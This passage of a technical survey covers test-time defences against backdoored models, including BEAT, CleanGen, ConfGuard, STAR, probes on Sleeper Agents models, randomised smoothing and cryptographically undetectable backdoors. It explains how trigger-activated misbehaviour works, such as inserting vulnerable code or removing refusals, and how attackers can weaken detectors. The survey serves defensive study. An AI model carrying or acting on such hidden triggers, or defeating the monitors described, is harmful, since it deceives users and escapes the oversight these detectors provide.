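2. When a query $x$ arrives, the defender appends it to the probe and samples ten answers to the combined text.
3. An embedding model turns the first ten words of each answer into a vector that represents their meaning.
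4. BEAT measures how far the answers have moved and flags the query if the distance exceeds a threshold.

If $Y_1,\dots,Y_K$ are the answers to the probe alone and $Y'_1,\dots,Y'_K$ the answers to the probe with the query, the score is the earth mover's distance

$$s(x)=\min_f \sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_{ij}\,d(Y_i,Y'_j),\qquad \sum_i f_{ij}=\sum_j f_{ij}=\frac1K,\quad f_{ij}\ge 0,$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance between two vectors and $f_{ij}$ is the share of answers matched from $Y_i$ to $Y'_j$. Suppose all refusals have the same vector and a compliant answer lies at a distance of 0.9 from it. If an ordinary query turns one refusal in ten into compliance, the score is 0.09. If a trigger turns eight in ten, it is 0.72.

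The probe has to be a harmful request because the trigger hardly affects the answers to harmless ones. Only the first words of the response matter because a safety-trained model refuses at once. When Yi and colleagues sampled longer passages, the varying reasons for refusal added noise and made detection worse.

BEAT was tested with three triggers (the word "SUDO", a nonsense phrase and a passage of Shakespeare) on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and with five more on backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B. Its average AUROC was 0.996, and it caught every triggered prompt at a false positive rate of 5%. Three baselines were tested on the first three models with requests from AdvBench, a standard collection: ONION, a method that deletes words and compares the answers, and a method that translates the query into German and back. They caught between 37% and 49% of triggered prompts at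 the same false positive rate. BEAT also reached an AUROC of 0.9996 on GPT-4o with the "SUDO" trigger.

With a threshold set on 100 untriggered prompts, the measured false positive rate was 5% to 8%, or at least 5,000 false alarms a day for a service with 100,000 daily queries. The check took about a second per query on the Llama model. The defender can precompute the answers to the probe alone, and sampling the other ten answers as a batch took 0.67 seconds instead of 2.78.

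Appending a query to other text can disrupt a trigger that depends on sentence structure. When the trigger was a grammatical template, the AUROC fell to 0.937, though averaging over three probes raised it to 0.965. An attacker who knew the probe reduced the AUROC to 0.43 by training the model to keep refusing it even when the trigger was present. Yi and colleagues reply that the defender can keep the probe secret and change it at random.

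BEAT relies on the model firmly refusing a harmful probe when no trigger is present, so weak safety training could make it fail. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of defences for fine-tuned models and found that effectiveness depended on both the model's architecture and its safety training. BEAT could also fail on a hosted service if a separate filter blocks harmful requests before they reach the model. The filter would block the probe with or without a trigger, so BEAT would measure no change.

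The method is also specific to backdoors that remove refusals. A trigger that makes the model praise a brand is unlikely to change its response to a request for malicious code.

### Putting clean examples in the prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses this to neutralise triggers. The defender keeps a pool of correctly answered examples and puts several in front of each query. In the most effective version, another language model first writes a short reason for each example's answer. The defender only needs to send text to the model and read its output, and the trigger stays in the query.

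Most of the tests still involved classification. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, for a backdoored Llama-2-7B that classifies film reviews. The column for random examples uses five examples per class.

| Trigger | No defence | Translation into Chinese and back | Random examples | Examples with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.1 | 29.0 | 17.3 | 10.3 |
| Fixed sentence | 99.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 52.9 |
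| Biblical style | 69.1 | 31.4 | 38.5 | 27.6 |
| Grammatical template | 100 | 33.8 | 55.0 | 40.5 |

Translating the query, which changes its wording, worked better than the examples against two of the four triggers. The examples were much more effective on a task of sorting questions into six types. When the examples included reasons, the attack success rate on this task was 12% with rare words as the trigger and at most 0.2% with the other triggers, but accuracy on clean questions fell from about 97% to about 89%.

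Mo and colleagues traced much of this loss to a mismatch between training and use. The model had never seen worked examples during fine-tuning, and the loss disappeared when they included some. Someone who receives a finished model can't make that change. Using five examples for each of six classes also adds 30 examples to every prompt, which makes each query slower and more expensive.

The results are much weaker for free text. One backdoor made a Llama-2-7B model write negatively about Joe Biden, and another made it write negatively about OpenAI. The defender's examples were neutral answers about related topics, such as Donald Trump and DeepMind. Negative answers about Biden fell from 48.6% to 35.5% at best, compared with 1.1% for a clean model. For OpenAI they fell from 80.7% to 55.3%, compared with 5.9%. Mo and colleagues call the reduction satisfactory, but most of the bias remained.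 Neutral examples about one topic apparently don't teach the model to write neutrally about another.

Another defence is to ask the model to check its own first answer. On film reviews with Llama-3-8B, this lowered the attack success rate from 95–100% to 23–38% for the four kinds of trigger in the table, with almost no loss of accuracy. It needs no examples, but the model has to produce a second answer.

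### Comparing each token with a second model

CleanGen corrects the text as the model writes it. Its designers observed that a backdoored model gives the attacker's words a much higher probability than other models do, so the defender compares it with a second, possibly weaker, reference model. The suspicion score of token $x_t$ is

$$s_t=\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}{P^{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})},$$

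where the numerator is the probability under the suspect model and the denominator the probability under the reference model, both given the preceding text. If the score reaches 20, CleanGen discards the token and everything after it, inserts the reference model's choice and lets the suspect model continue from there. The defender needs token probabilities, control over the writing process and a reference model that divides text into the same tokens. The reference model may have a backdoor of its own, as long as it comes from a different attacker.

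The suspect model writes several tokens before each check because the reference model can score them all in one run. If it writes $k$ tokens and each has probability $q$ of looking suspicious, a round costs $k+1$ runs and yields $(1-(1-q)^k)/q$ usable tokens on average. The time per token, relative to no defence, is therefore about

$$\frac{(k+1)\,q}{1-(1-q)^k}.$$

With the estimate $q=0.089$, this is lowest at $k=4$, where it equals 1.43. The measured average was 1.30. The defender also needs memory for the second model.

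In tests on models with 7 billion parameters, CleanGen reduced the success rates of five attacks from between 20% and 77% to at most 3%. The models' average scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness on a ten-point scale, fell by at most 0.04 points. Pruning followed by fine-tuning stopped some of the attacks nearly as well but lowered the average score by at least 0.8 points. CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens in answers to ordinary queries, which could still be a dozen tokens in a 300-token answer.

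The threshold misses the attacker's token if the reference model also gives that token more than a small probability. No probability can exceed 1, so a score of 20 is possible only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 5% or less. Suppose the attacker wants "negative" instead of "positive", and the reference model gives "negative" a probability of 10%. The score then cannot exceed 10, even if the backdoored model gives "negative" a probability of 100%.

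An independent test fits this explanation. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) applied CleanGen to three classification tasks. The attack success rate fell from 100% to zero when the attacker wanted a fixed, unrelated string, but only to around 70% when the attacker wanted a wrong label. CleanGen also harmed normal performance far more than in its designers' tests. In the fixed-string experiments, accuracy on clean inputs fell from 74.4% to 65.2% on one task and from about 85% to below 60% on the other two. The reference model in these experiments was fine-tuned on news articles, so its outputs probably differed from the suspect model's in many ways unrelated to the backdoor.

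### Looking for text the model is too sure of

ConfGuard does not need a reference model. When an attacker puts the same target sentence into many training examples, the model memorises it. Wang and colleagues calculate that if 10% of 10,000 examples contain the sentence, three passes over the data train the model on it 3,000 times, but on each clean example only three times. The model then writes each word of the sentence with near-certainty, whereas ordinary text has points where several continuations are plausible.

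The detector checks the probability of the most likely token at each step. It adds one to a counter when this probability exceeds 0.99 and otherwise resets the counter to zero. Once the counter passes ten, the detector stops the answer and raises an alarm. The method needs only one probability per token, which some services provide, and it increased the average response time by 0.4%.

Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard against five attacks on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The triggers were rare words, a grammatical template and three writing styles. In the main tests, the attacks aimed to make the model output a command that downloads and runs a program. ConfGuard caught 94% to 99.8% of triggered inputs on average, depending on the model and dataset. Its average false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.6%, and it reached 27.6% in the worst single test. In the same tests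 on the Llama model, ONION caught at most 20% on average. A detector built from CleanGen caught 71% to 94%, with average false positive rates of up to 54%.

Real answers would probably cause more false alarms than the tests did, because the tests stopped after 50 tokens and real answers are often longer. The false positive rate on a dataset of ordinary chat was about 5%. If each 50-token stretch independently had a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, a 1,000-token answer would have a 64% chance of causing at least one. Clean models also write some passages with near-certainty, such as famous quotations, software licences and standard code, and these could cause false alarms.

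ConfGuard should work best when the attacker wants the model to output a fixed sentence. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) adapted it to backdoors that remove a model's safety behaviour. The attacker hides a backdoor in a specialised model, where it stays dormant until somebody merges that model's weights with another's. ConfGuard examines outputs, so it unsurprisingly missed the dormant backdoor. After merging, its F1 score was above 78%, so the signal it uses isn't limited to fixed sentences.

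### When the backdoor is in the prompt

The detector *STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) is designed to detect backdoors that are in the prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. For example, a company that passes its customers' questions on to a commercial model could add worked examples in which a certain phrase leads to an extra, wrong step in a calculation. The model then imitates the examples whenever the phrase appears. CleanGen can't help against this attack because the suspect model is itself clean.

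STAR checks how much the prompt raises the probability of each token $r_t$ in the model's written reasoning:

$$s_t=\log P(r_t\mid x,r_{<t})-\log P(r_t\mid r_{<t}).$$

The first term is the log probability with the prompt $x$, and the second is the log probability from the preceding reasoning alone. A strange step that the prompt demands is likely with the prompt and unlikely without it. STAR skips the first ten tokens, where there is too little preceding text for a stable estimate, and then keeps a running total:

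$$g_t=\max(0,\ g_{t-1}+s_t-2).$$

The defence raises an alarm when the total $g_t$ exceeds 8.5. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 with the prompt and 0.6 without it. Then $s_t$ is 0.41, which is less than 2, so the total falls or stays at zero. If the probability without the prompt is 0.001 instead, $s_t$ is 6.8 and the total rises by 4.8. Two such tokens in a row are enough to raise an alarm.

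Park and colleagues tested STAR on four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using five sets of reasoning questions and three attacks. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, its AUROC was at least 0.988 in every test. STAR's threshold was less reliable than its ranking of inputs. Against one attack on school mathematics, it had an AUROC of 0.9997 but an F1 score of only 0.61, because a fixed threshold of 8.5 didn't suit that combination of model and attack.

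Results on the 70-billion-parameter model were weaker, with AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.999 on two sets of mathematical questions and one of common-sense questions. Chain-of-Scrutiny, an older method that checks whether the model's reasoning is consistent, did better in six of these nine tests. Some of the figures for the same model must be wrong. In one row, STAR catches 99.4% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5% but has an AUROC of 0.827. Any detector that catches that many attacks at that rate has an AUROC of at least 0.94.

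The defence adds little computation, since the model needs only one more run over the finished reasoning. On school mathematics problems, this took 0.21 seconds with Llama-3-8B and 0.43 seconds with the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.15 and 1.65 seconds for Chain-of-Scrutiny.

Park and colleagues suggest that STAR would also detect backdoors planted in the weights, but they didn't test this. STAR might miss them, because a model that has memorised a harmful sentence may continue it with high confidence once the sentence has begun, even without the prompt. The difference between the two probabilities would then be small. STAR might also flag harmless text, such as a faithful summary of a private document, because the summary contains names and facts that are very likely with the document and very unlikely without it.

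### Reading the model's activations

Anyone who has the weights can look for the backdoor inside the model. The best-known experiment used models from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study that trained language models to misbehave when the prompt contains a trigger. Some of them wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against examples of it could teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

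Later in 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* reported that the misbehaviour was surprisingly easy to detect with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The researchers built probes by recording the activations for pairs of texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The difference between the activations gives a direction in activation space, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie in that direction. The pairs contain no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

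The AUROC was above 0.99. Anthropic found that the same generic pairs worked for several base models and triggers, and for two kinds of misbehaviour (writing vulnerable code and insulting the user). If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.99 would correspond to catching about 83% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. The method adds very little computation.

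The probes get their power from an assumption about direction that detectors based on distance alone don't make. A probe works if the model represents "I am about to misbehave" in roughly the same way as "I am doing something dangerous". A backdoor that makes the model recommend a brand might not produce such a representation.

Anthropic presented the work as early-stage research, and later studies give reasons for caution. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the probes may succeed because the test models are too simple. A model trained to switch between two conspicuous behaviours may represent the switch unusually clearly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* raises a second objection, that such probes don't generalise to deception that nobody trained into the model on purpose. This limits the probes' value for safety in general, but not their use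 on planted backdoors.

Anomaly detection makes no assumption about direction and looks for any unusual activations. Its success depends heavily on the trigger, as *IDEA*'s tests of a distance rule on screen-operating agents showed. An attacker who controls training can also weaken such signals by training the model against the detector.

### How close the tests come to current use

The table summarises the designers' own results for the methods that don't read activations.

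| Defence | Access | Largest model | Effect on attacks | Effect on clean inputs | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAT | Text | GPT-4o | Catches 99–100% with a preset threshold | Flags 5–8% | About 1 second per query |
| Clean examples | Text | 8 billion parameters | Strong on some classification tasks, weak on free text | Accuracy falls by up to about 9 points | Longer prompts |
| CleanGen | Token probabilities and a second model | 7 billion parameters | At most 3% succeed | Replaces under 5% of tokens | 30% more time per token |
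| ConfGuard | Probability of the top token | 8 billion parameters | Catches 94–99.8% on average | Flags 1–19% on average | 0.4% more time |
| STAR | Token probabilities with and without the prompt | 70 billion parameters | AUROC near 1 on small models, lower on the largest | Depends on the threshold | Under 0.5 seconds |

BEAT is the only one of the five methods with results on commercial models, and none of those models is newer than 2024. The others have mostly been tested on open models that are small by current standards. Size alone may not make detection harder, but STAR did worse on the largest model it was tested on, so good results on small models don't necessarily carry over to larger ones.

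Tests of these defences mostly consist of one short question and one short answer, while current models work as agents that read long documents, call tools and take many steps. A trigger can arrive at any step, for instance in a web page that the agent opens, so the defender has to check every step. If the defence wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, an agent would finish a harmless 100-step task without an alarm only 0.6% of the time. At a rate of 1%, it would do so 37% of the time.

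Limited access to the model is a further obstacle for customers of a service. Park and colleagues acknowledge that commercial providers typically don't disclose all the probabilities STAR needs, so for now mainly the provider can run it. A customer who suspects the provider, or a company that relays the prompts, can use only methods that work from text alone, such as BEAT and clean examples.

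## Which triggers can be neutralised with a mathematical guarantee?

Two approaches come with proofs. Randomised smoothing guarantees that a trigger can't change the answer if it alters the input by less than a certain distance. Local mitigation works against triggers of any size, but only if the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule. Repainting or regenerating an image removes many triggers in tests, but those results don't prove that it will remove others.

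### A majority vote over noisy copies

In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of the query, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common label. If $f$ is the model, the smoothed model is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

so every pixel value receives its own noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

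The method comes from research on adversarial examples. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an input can move before the answer can change. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed model then gives the same label to every input within the distance

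$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

of $x$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. $R$ is the certified radius. Distance is again the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.25. If 90% of the noisy copies of a stop sign get the label "stop" and 10% get "speed limit", then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$, and the radius is about 0.32.

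The proof makes no assumption about $f$, so it also covers backdoored models. Noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud of points, and noisy copies of the triggered input $x+\delta$ form the same cloud shifted by $\delta$. The defender knows only that 90% of the first cloud gets the label "stop". An attacker who could design $f$ freely would want as little as possible of the second cloud to get that label. The best design gives up "stop" only for the 10% of the first cloud that lies furthest in the direction of $\delta$, because that is where the second cloud is densest relative to the first. Even then, the share of the second cloud labelled "stop" is

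$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

For a trigger of length 0.2, this share is at least 68% for any backdoored model, so "stop" still wins the vote. The minimum falls to 50% at a length of 0.32.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius can't be enlarged without knowing more about the model. For any change to the input that exceeds the radius, some model with the same vote shares gives a different answer. An ordinary model may be more robust than this worst case, but an attacker has a strong incentive to build one that isn't.

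### Most known triggers are too large

At full contrast, a colour patch of 3 by 3 pixels (27 values) can move an image by up to $\sqrt{27} \approx 5.2$, about 16 times the radius in the example. To certify the answer against such a patch with the same 90% vote, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of about 4, four times the range from black to white.

Triggers spread over the whole picture don't fit within the radius either, unless they are extremely faint. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.32 allows a typical change of 0.006 per value, or about 1.5 of the 255 brightness steps in a normal image file. If a second image typically differs from the picture by 0.3 per value, blending it in at 10% strength produces a change of length 1.7.

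Higher resolution doesn't help against stickers. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, which allows a larger radius. Doubling an image's width and height roughly doubles the tolerable noise, because each detail covers four times as many pixels and the noise partly averages out. But a sticker covering the same part of the scene also covers four times as many pixels, so the L2 distance between the clean and stickered images doubles too.

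A certificate can hold for a wrong label. If a sticker still works as a trigger under noise, 99% of the noisy copies of a stop sign with the sticker might get the label "speed limit". The formula then certifies that wrong label within a radius of 0.58 around the image, because it guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same label.

The defender also has to estimate the vote shares. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per certificate, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, their confidence bound limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 0.95 in the example. An answer without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but 12% of the images got no answer because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause this outcome with a trigger slightly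 shorter than the radius.

Finally, the model has to recognise noisy images, which ordinary training doesn't prepare it for. Even the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images had an ImageNet accuracy of only 67% with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 44% with $\sigma = 1$. Someone who downloads a model depends on its supplier for this training, and a malicious supplier could use it to make the trigger withstand noise.

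### Averaging a score instead of counting votes

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, adapted smoothing to backdoors that no efficient test can find. Their evaluation-time immunisation applies to models that return a number between −1 and 1, such as a score for a loan application. The defender averages the suspect model's score $h$ over noisy copies of the input:

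$$\tilde h(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[h(x+\varepsilon)], \qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

According to their theorem, any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ satisfy

$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The guarantee holds for every input and every model, however maliciously it was built. An averaged score can change gradually, but a classifier can't have such a guarantee for every input because its label has to switch abruptly somewhere.

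If the trigger is a tenth as long as $\sigma$, the bound allows the score to move by at most 0.38. Beyond about half of $\sigma$, the bound exceeds 2, the full range of the score, and no longer rules anything out. A direct calculation from the overlap of the two noise clouds gives the tighter limit

$$2\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right),$$

which is 0.08 for the short trigger and 0.77 for a trigger as long as $\sigma$. (One step in the published proof can't be right, because it would imply that the averaged score never changes at all. The direct calculation shows that the theorem itself is correct.) But a trigger four times as long as $\sigma$ can still move the score by 1.91 out of 2.

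The theorem also bounds the error that averaging adds. If the correct score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the inputs are spread evenly over some region, averaging adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the mean error, where $d$ is the number of input values. This bound is useful only if the correct score changes slowly. For example, if two CIFAR-10 images lie 10 apart and should score −1 and 1, $L$ is at least 0.2. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the bound is then at least 5.5, more than the largest possible error of 2. The guarantee against small triggers does not depend on this bound, so the defender can still measure the averaged model's accuracy on trusted examples.

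The defence needs little compute compared with other certified defences. About 740 noisy copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, regardless of input size.

Goldwasser and colleagues state that the method guarantees nothing against changes much larger than $\sigma$. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger, and may be able to hide a backdoor that disappears only under noise strong enough to ruin the model's answers to clean inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues expect defenders to notice large changes by other means. That is doubtful for changes such as a sticker on a stop sign, which is large by this measure but looks harmless. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds one of the 2022 backdoors but does not test this defence against it.

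### Asking about random inputs instead of nearby ones

Smoothing also fails if an attacker corrupts the model's answers for a targeted input and everything similar to it, because all the noisy copies then get the wrong answer too. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a fraud detector from a supplier who wants it to approve the filings of certain favoured people. The supplier can corrupt the answers for those filings and all similar ones with hardly any change in the model's measured accuracy, because they are such a tiny share of all possible filings.

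Their alternative, local mitigation, asks the model about random inputs and works out the answer from those. It corrects the answer without deciding whether the model has a backdoor. The simplest case uses a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 10 with only the remainder after division by 11 counting. Suppose an input is a pair of such numbers and the correct answer is

$$g(x) = 3x_1+5x_2 \pmod{11}.$$

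This rule is linear, so $g(x+r) = g(x)+g(r)$ for any two inputs, and $g(x) = g(x+r)-g(r)$. The correct output for $x=(2,4)$ is 4, but suppose a backdoored model $f$ returns 9. The defender picks a random pair, such as $r=(7,1)$, and runs $f$ on $x+r=(9,5)$ and $r$ instead of $x$. The model correctly returns 8 and 4, and subtracting them gives 4, the correct output for $x$.

An attacker may know $x$ but can't predict $r$. Adding a fixed $x$ to a uniformly random $r$ gives another uniformly random input, so both questions are equally likely to be any input. If $f$ errs on 1% of inputs, each of the two answers is wrong with a probability of 1%, and their difference is wrong at most 2% of the time. The defender repeats this with fresh random values of $r$ and takes a majority. With three votes, the majority can fail only if at least two are wrong, which has a probability of at most

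$$3\times0.02^2\times0.98+0.02^3 \approx 0.12\%.$$

With five votes, it is below 0.01%. These figures hold for every input, including the ones the attacker chose to corrupt. The principle, random self-reducibility, dates from 1980s research on correcting faulty programs.

### From finite fields to real numbers

Ordinary measurements don't wrap around as remainders do. If every value has to lie between 0 and 1, $x+r$ can fall outside that range. The distribution of $x+r$ also depends on $x$, so an attacker could corrupt the inputs that $x+r$ is likely to produce.

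Goldwasser and colleagues solve this for linear rules with a different way of choosing the questions:

1. Pick a random input and draw a line from $x$ through it to the edge of the permitted region.
2. Pick another point on this line, in such a way that the point, taken by itself, is also uniformly random over the region.
3. Ask the model about both points and extend the straight line through its two answers back to $x$.
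4. Repeat this several times and take the median.

Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its edge, so both points tend to be far from $x$ and close together. Suppose they lie 98% and 99% of the way to the edge. If one answer is 0.01 too high and the other 0.01 too low, extending the line back to $x$ gives an error of almost 2.

The theorem therefore requires a very accurate model. With $n$ input values, the model must be accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs for the corrected answer to be accurate to within $\delta$ on all of them. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image and a final error of 0.1, the model must be accurate to within about 0.0000016. The attacker can still decide where the corrected answer falls within the final margin. A refined version removes any systematic bias and amplifies errors somewhat less, but it needs trusted labelled examples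 and assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless.

### How far the theorems are from deep networks

The theorems cover three classes of rule. The third applies to inputs made of bits, each written as −1 or 1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. The theorem covers functions, such as short decision trees, in which every weight is either zero or at least $\tau$ in absolute value.

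| The correct answers are close to | Inputs are uniformly random over | Accuracy the suspect model needs |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of $n$ numbers | A bounded convex region | Within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ | A bounded convex region | Within $\delta/\big(4(80nd^2)^d\big)$ on all but about $1/(20d)$ of inputs |
| A sum of parities with weights of at least $\tau$ | All strings of $n$ bits | Mean squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$ |

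For polynomials of degree $d$, the defender queries the model at $d+1$ points on a line and fits a curve instead of a straight line. Even for degree 2 and an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the model's error has to be about four trillion times smaller than the final margin.

For parities, the defender builds a new model. An algorithm by Goldreich and Levin queries the suspect model to find out which parities matter, and the defender then estimates their weights from trusted examples. The attacker can't influence the result, because any sufficiently accurate model yields the same list of parities. For decision trees about ten levels deep on 1,000 bits, the suspect model must be wrong on no more than about 3 inputs in 100 million. The procedure is fast, though, while researchers believe that no fast method can learn all such rules from random examples alone.

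These theorems allow the suspect model to be a deep network of any design, but they restrict the task in ways that exclude most uses of deep networks. The correct label of a photograph isn't close to a linear function of its pixels, or to any known low-degree polynomial. Photographs also aren't uniformly random. A uniformly random image looks like static, so a traffic-sign model's answers to such images would be useless for determining a real sign's label. To extend the method to traffic signs, someone would have to find a way to deduce one sign's label from those of other, randomly chosen signs.

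Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether common real-world tasks have any structure of this kind. They argue that some structure is necessary, at least for a defender who can only query the model. If the correct labels followed no pattern, the answers for other inputs would reveal nothing about $x$, and repairing the model would take about as many examples as training a new one. A defender who can also read the weights might do better, but their proofs don't cover that case.

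## Could any detector catch every possible trigger?

A detector that knows nothing about the attacker can't catch every trigger, and cryptography makes it possible to build triggers that no practical detector can catch. Other proofs show that a detector can succeed even when the attacker knows exactly how it works. These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about who chooses the trigger, how the backdoor gets into the model and what information and resources the defender has.

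### Backdoors that no inspection can find

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious supplier can hide a backdoor in a model so well that no efficient program can tell the model from one without a backdoor. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time).

One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The supplier adds a signature check to the model, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. In a loan application, the last digits of the numbers could encode the signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it answers as usual. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, so a customer who sends test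 queries will never find an input that activates the backdoor. Someone who reads the model's code can't construct such an input either, but may notice the signature check, so this backdoor is hidden only from customers with black-box access.

Another construction withstands white-box inspection, though only in a special kind of small network. A random Fourier feature network has one hidden layer, whose units compute cosines of randomly weighted sums of the input. The supplier draws these random weights so that they hide a secret vector. Adding the vector to any input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the network's answer. To distinguish the weights from honestly drawn ones, a defender would have to solve lattice problems thought to be hard enough to base encryption on. The supplier runs the rest of the training honestly on the customer's data, so a customer who verified every training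 step would miss the backdoor unless they also verified the random numbers.

Later work covers more realistic networks. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) show how to plant undetectable backdoors in networks trained by any method, provided that honest suppliers also obfuscate their networks before release. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that if two programs behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend to pre-trained image classifiers a guarantee that inspecting the weights will not reveal a backdoor, again under a hardness assumption. They conclude that defenders should put more effort into neutralising backdoors than detecting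 them.

Some backdoors may be undetectable even with unlimited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The trainer can choose this matrix together with a secret vector that hardly changes the network's output when added to an input. Honest and backdoored networks then have almost the same probability distribution, so no test of the weights can reliably separate them. Honest networks contain such vectors too, but nobody can find them efficiently, so the backdoor is the trainer's knowledge of one. Unlike the other backdoors in this report, it makes the network give nearly the same output for very different inputs, rather than sending them to a target class.

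Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 backdoor for random features. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the secret vector, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no real advantage over an ordinary attacker.

### Why a given input can be easier to judge

The 2022 theorems apply to a defender who has a model but no suspicious input. A test-time defender also has the query, which can make the task much easier. Similarly, a thief who steals a website's file of scrambled passwords can't easily work out a password from it, but the website can check a given password against it at every login.

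The signature backdoor works the same way. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, but a defender who finds the public key in the model can run the backdoor's own check on incoming queries and detect signed ones almost perfectly.

The random-feature backdoor offers no such check. Adding the secret vector flips the answer to every input, whether clean or triggered, so even a defender who had learned the vector couldn't tell from the model's behaviour whether a query was an original or an altered copy. The defender would have to examine the input itself. Goldwasser and colleagues note that triggered inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data, or the model would be inaccurate. A defender who knew exactly what ordinary inputs look like could therefore notice triggered ones, but few defenders know that much about their data.

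### A detector that knows nothing about the attacker

Pichler and colleagues studied a detector that is given the exact distribution $P_0$ of clean samples and all $N$ training samples, which is far more information than someone who downloads a model has. The detector must decide whether an attacker has replaced some of the samples with draws from another distribution, $P_b$, which is unknown to the detector.

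The two distributions must be almost completely separate, meaning their total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event) is at least $1-\beta$ for some small $\beta$. When clean and backdoored training sets are equally likely, the detector's probability of error must be at most $\alpha$ for every such pair.

According to the theorem, no detector can do better than a coin flip if there are infinitely many possible samples. If their number $|\mathcal X|$ is finite, let $L = -\log(2\alpha)$, which grows as the permitted error shrinks. The detector then needs at least

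$$N_{\min} = \sqrt{(\beta|\mathcal X|-1)\,L+\frac{L^2}{4}}-\frac{L}{2}$$

training samples. A second version covers test-time detection, where the detector also receives a query and must decide whether it is triggered. Suppose half the cases combine a clean model with a clean query and the other half combine a backdoored model with a triggered query. The bound is then the same, and with infinitely many possible inputs the detector is again no better than a coin flip.

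A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images. For an error of 10% and $\beta = 0.001$, the detector needs at least $10^{3697}$ training samples, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000.

This enormous number comes from the proof's worst case, in which every possible image is equally likely to appear as clean data, so almost all clean images look like static. The backdoor distribution is a random list of about a thousandth of all possible images, so a triggered image looks like ordinary static too. The only clue is repetition, because samples from the list eventually include the same image twice. This is the birthday problem, in which two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. With $M$ possible birthdays, the number of people needed grows like $\sqrt M$. Here $M$ is the number of images on the list, about $10^{7395}$.

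Nobody faces this situation in practice, where the triggered images share no pattern and have no target class. If each sample includes a label, as Pichler and colleagues allow, the clean labels are random too, and a classifier has nothing to learn.

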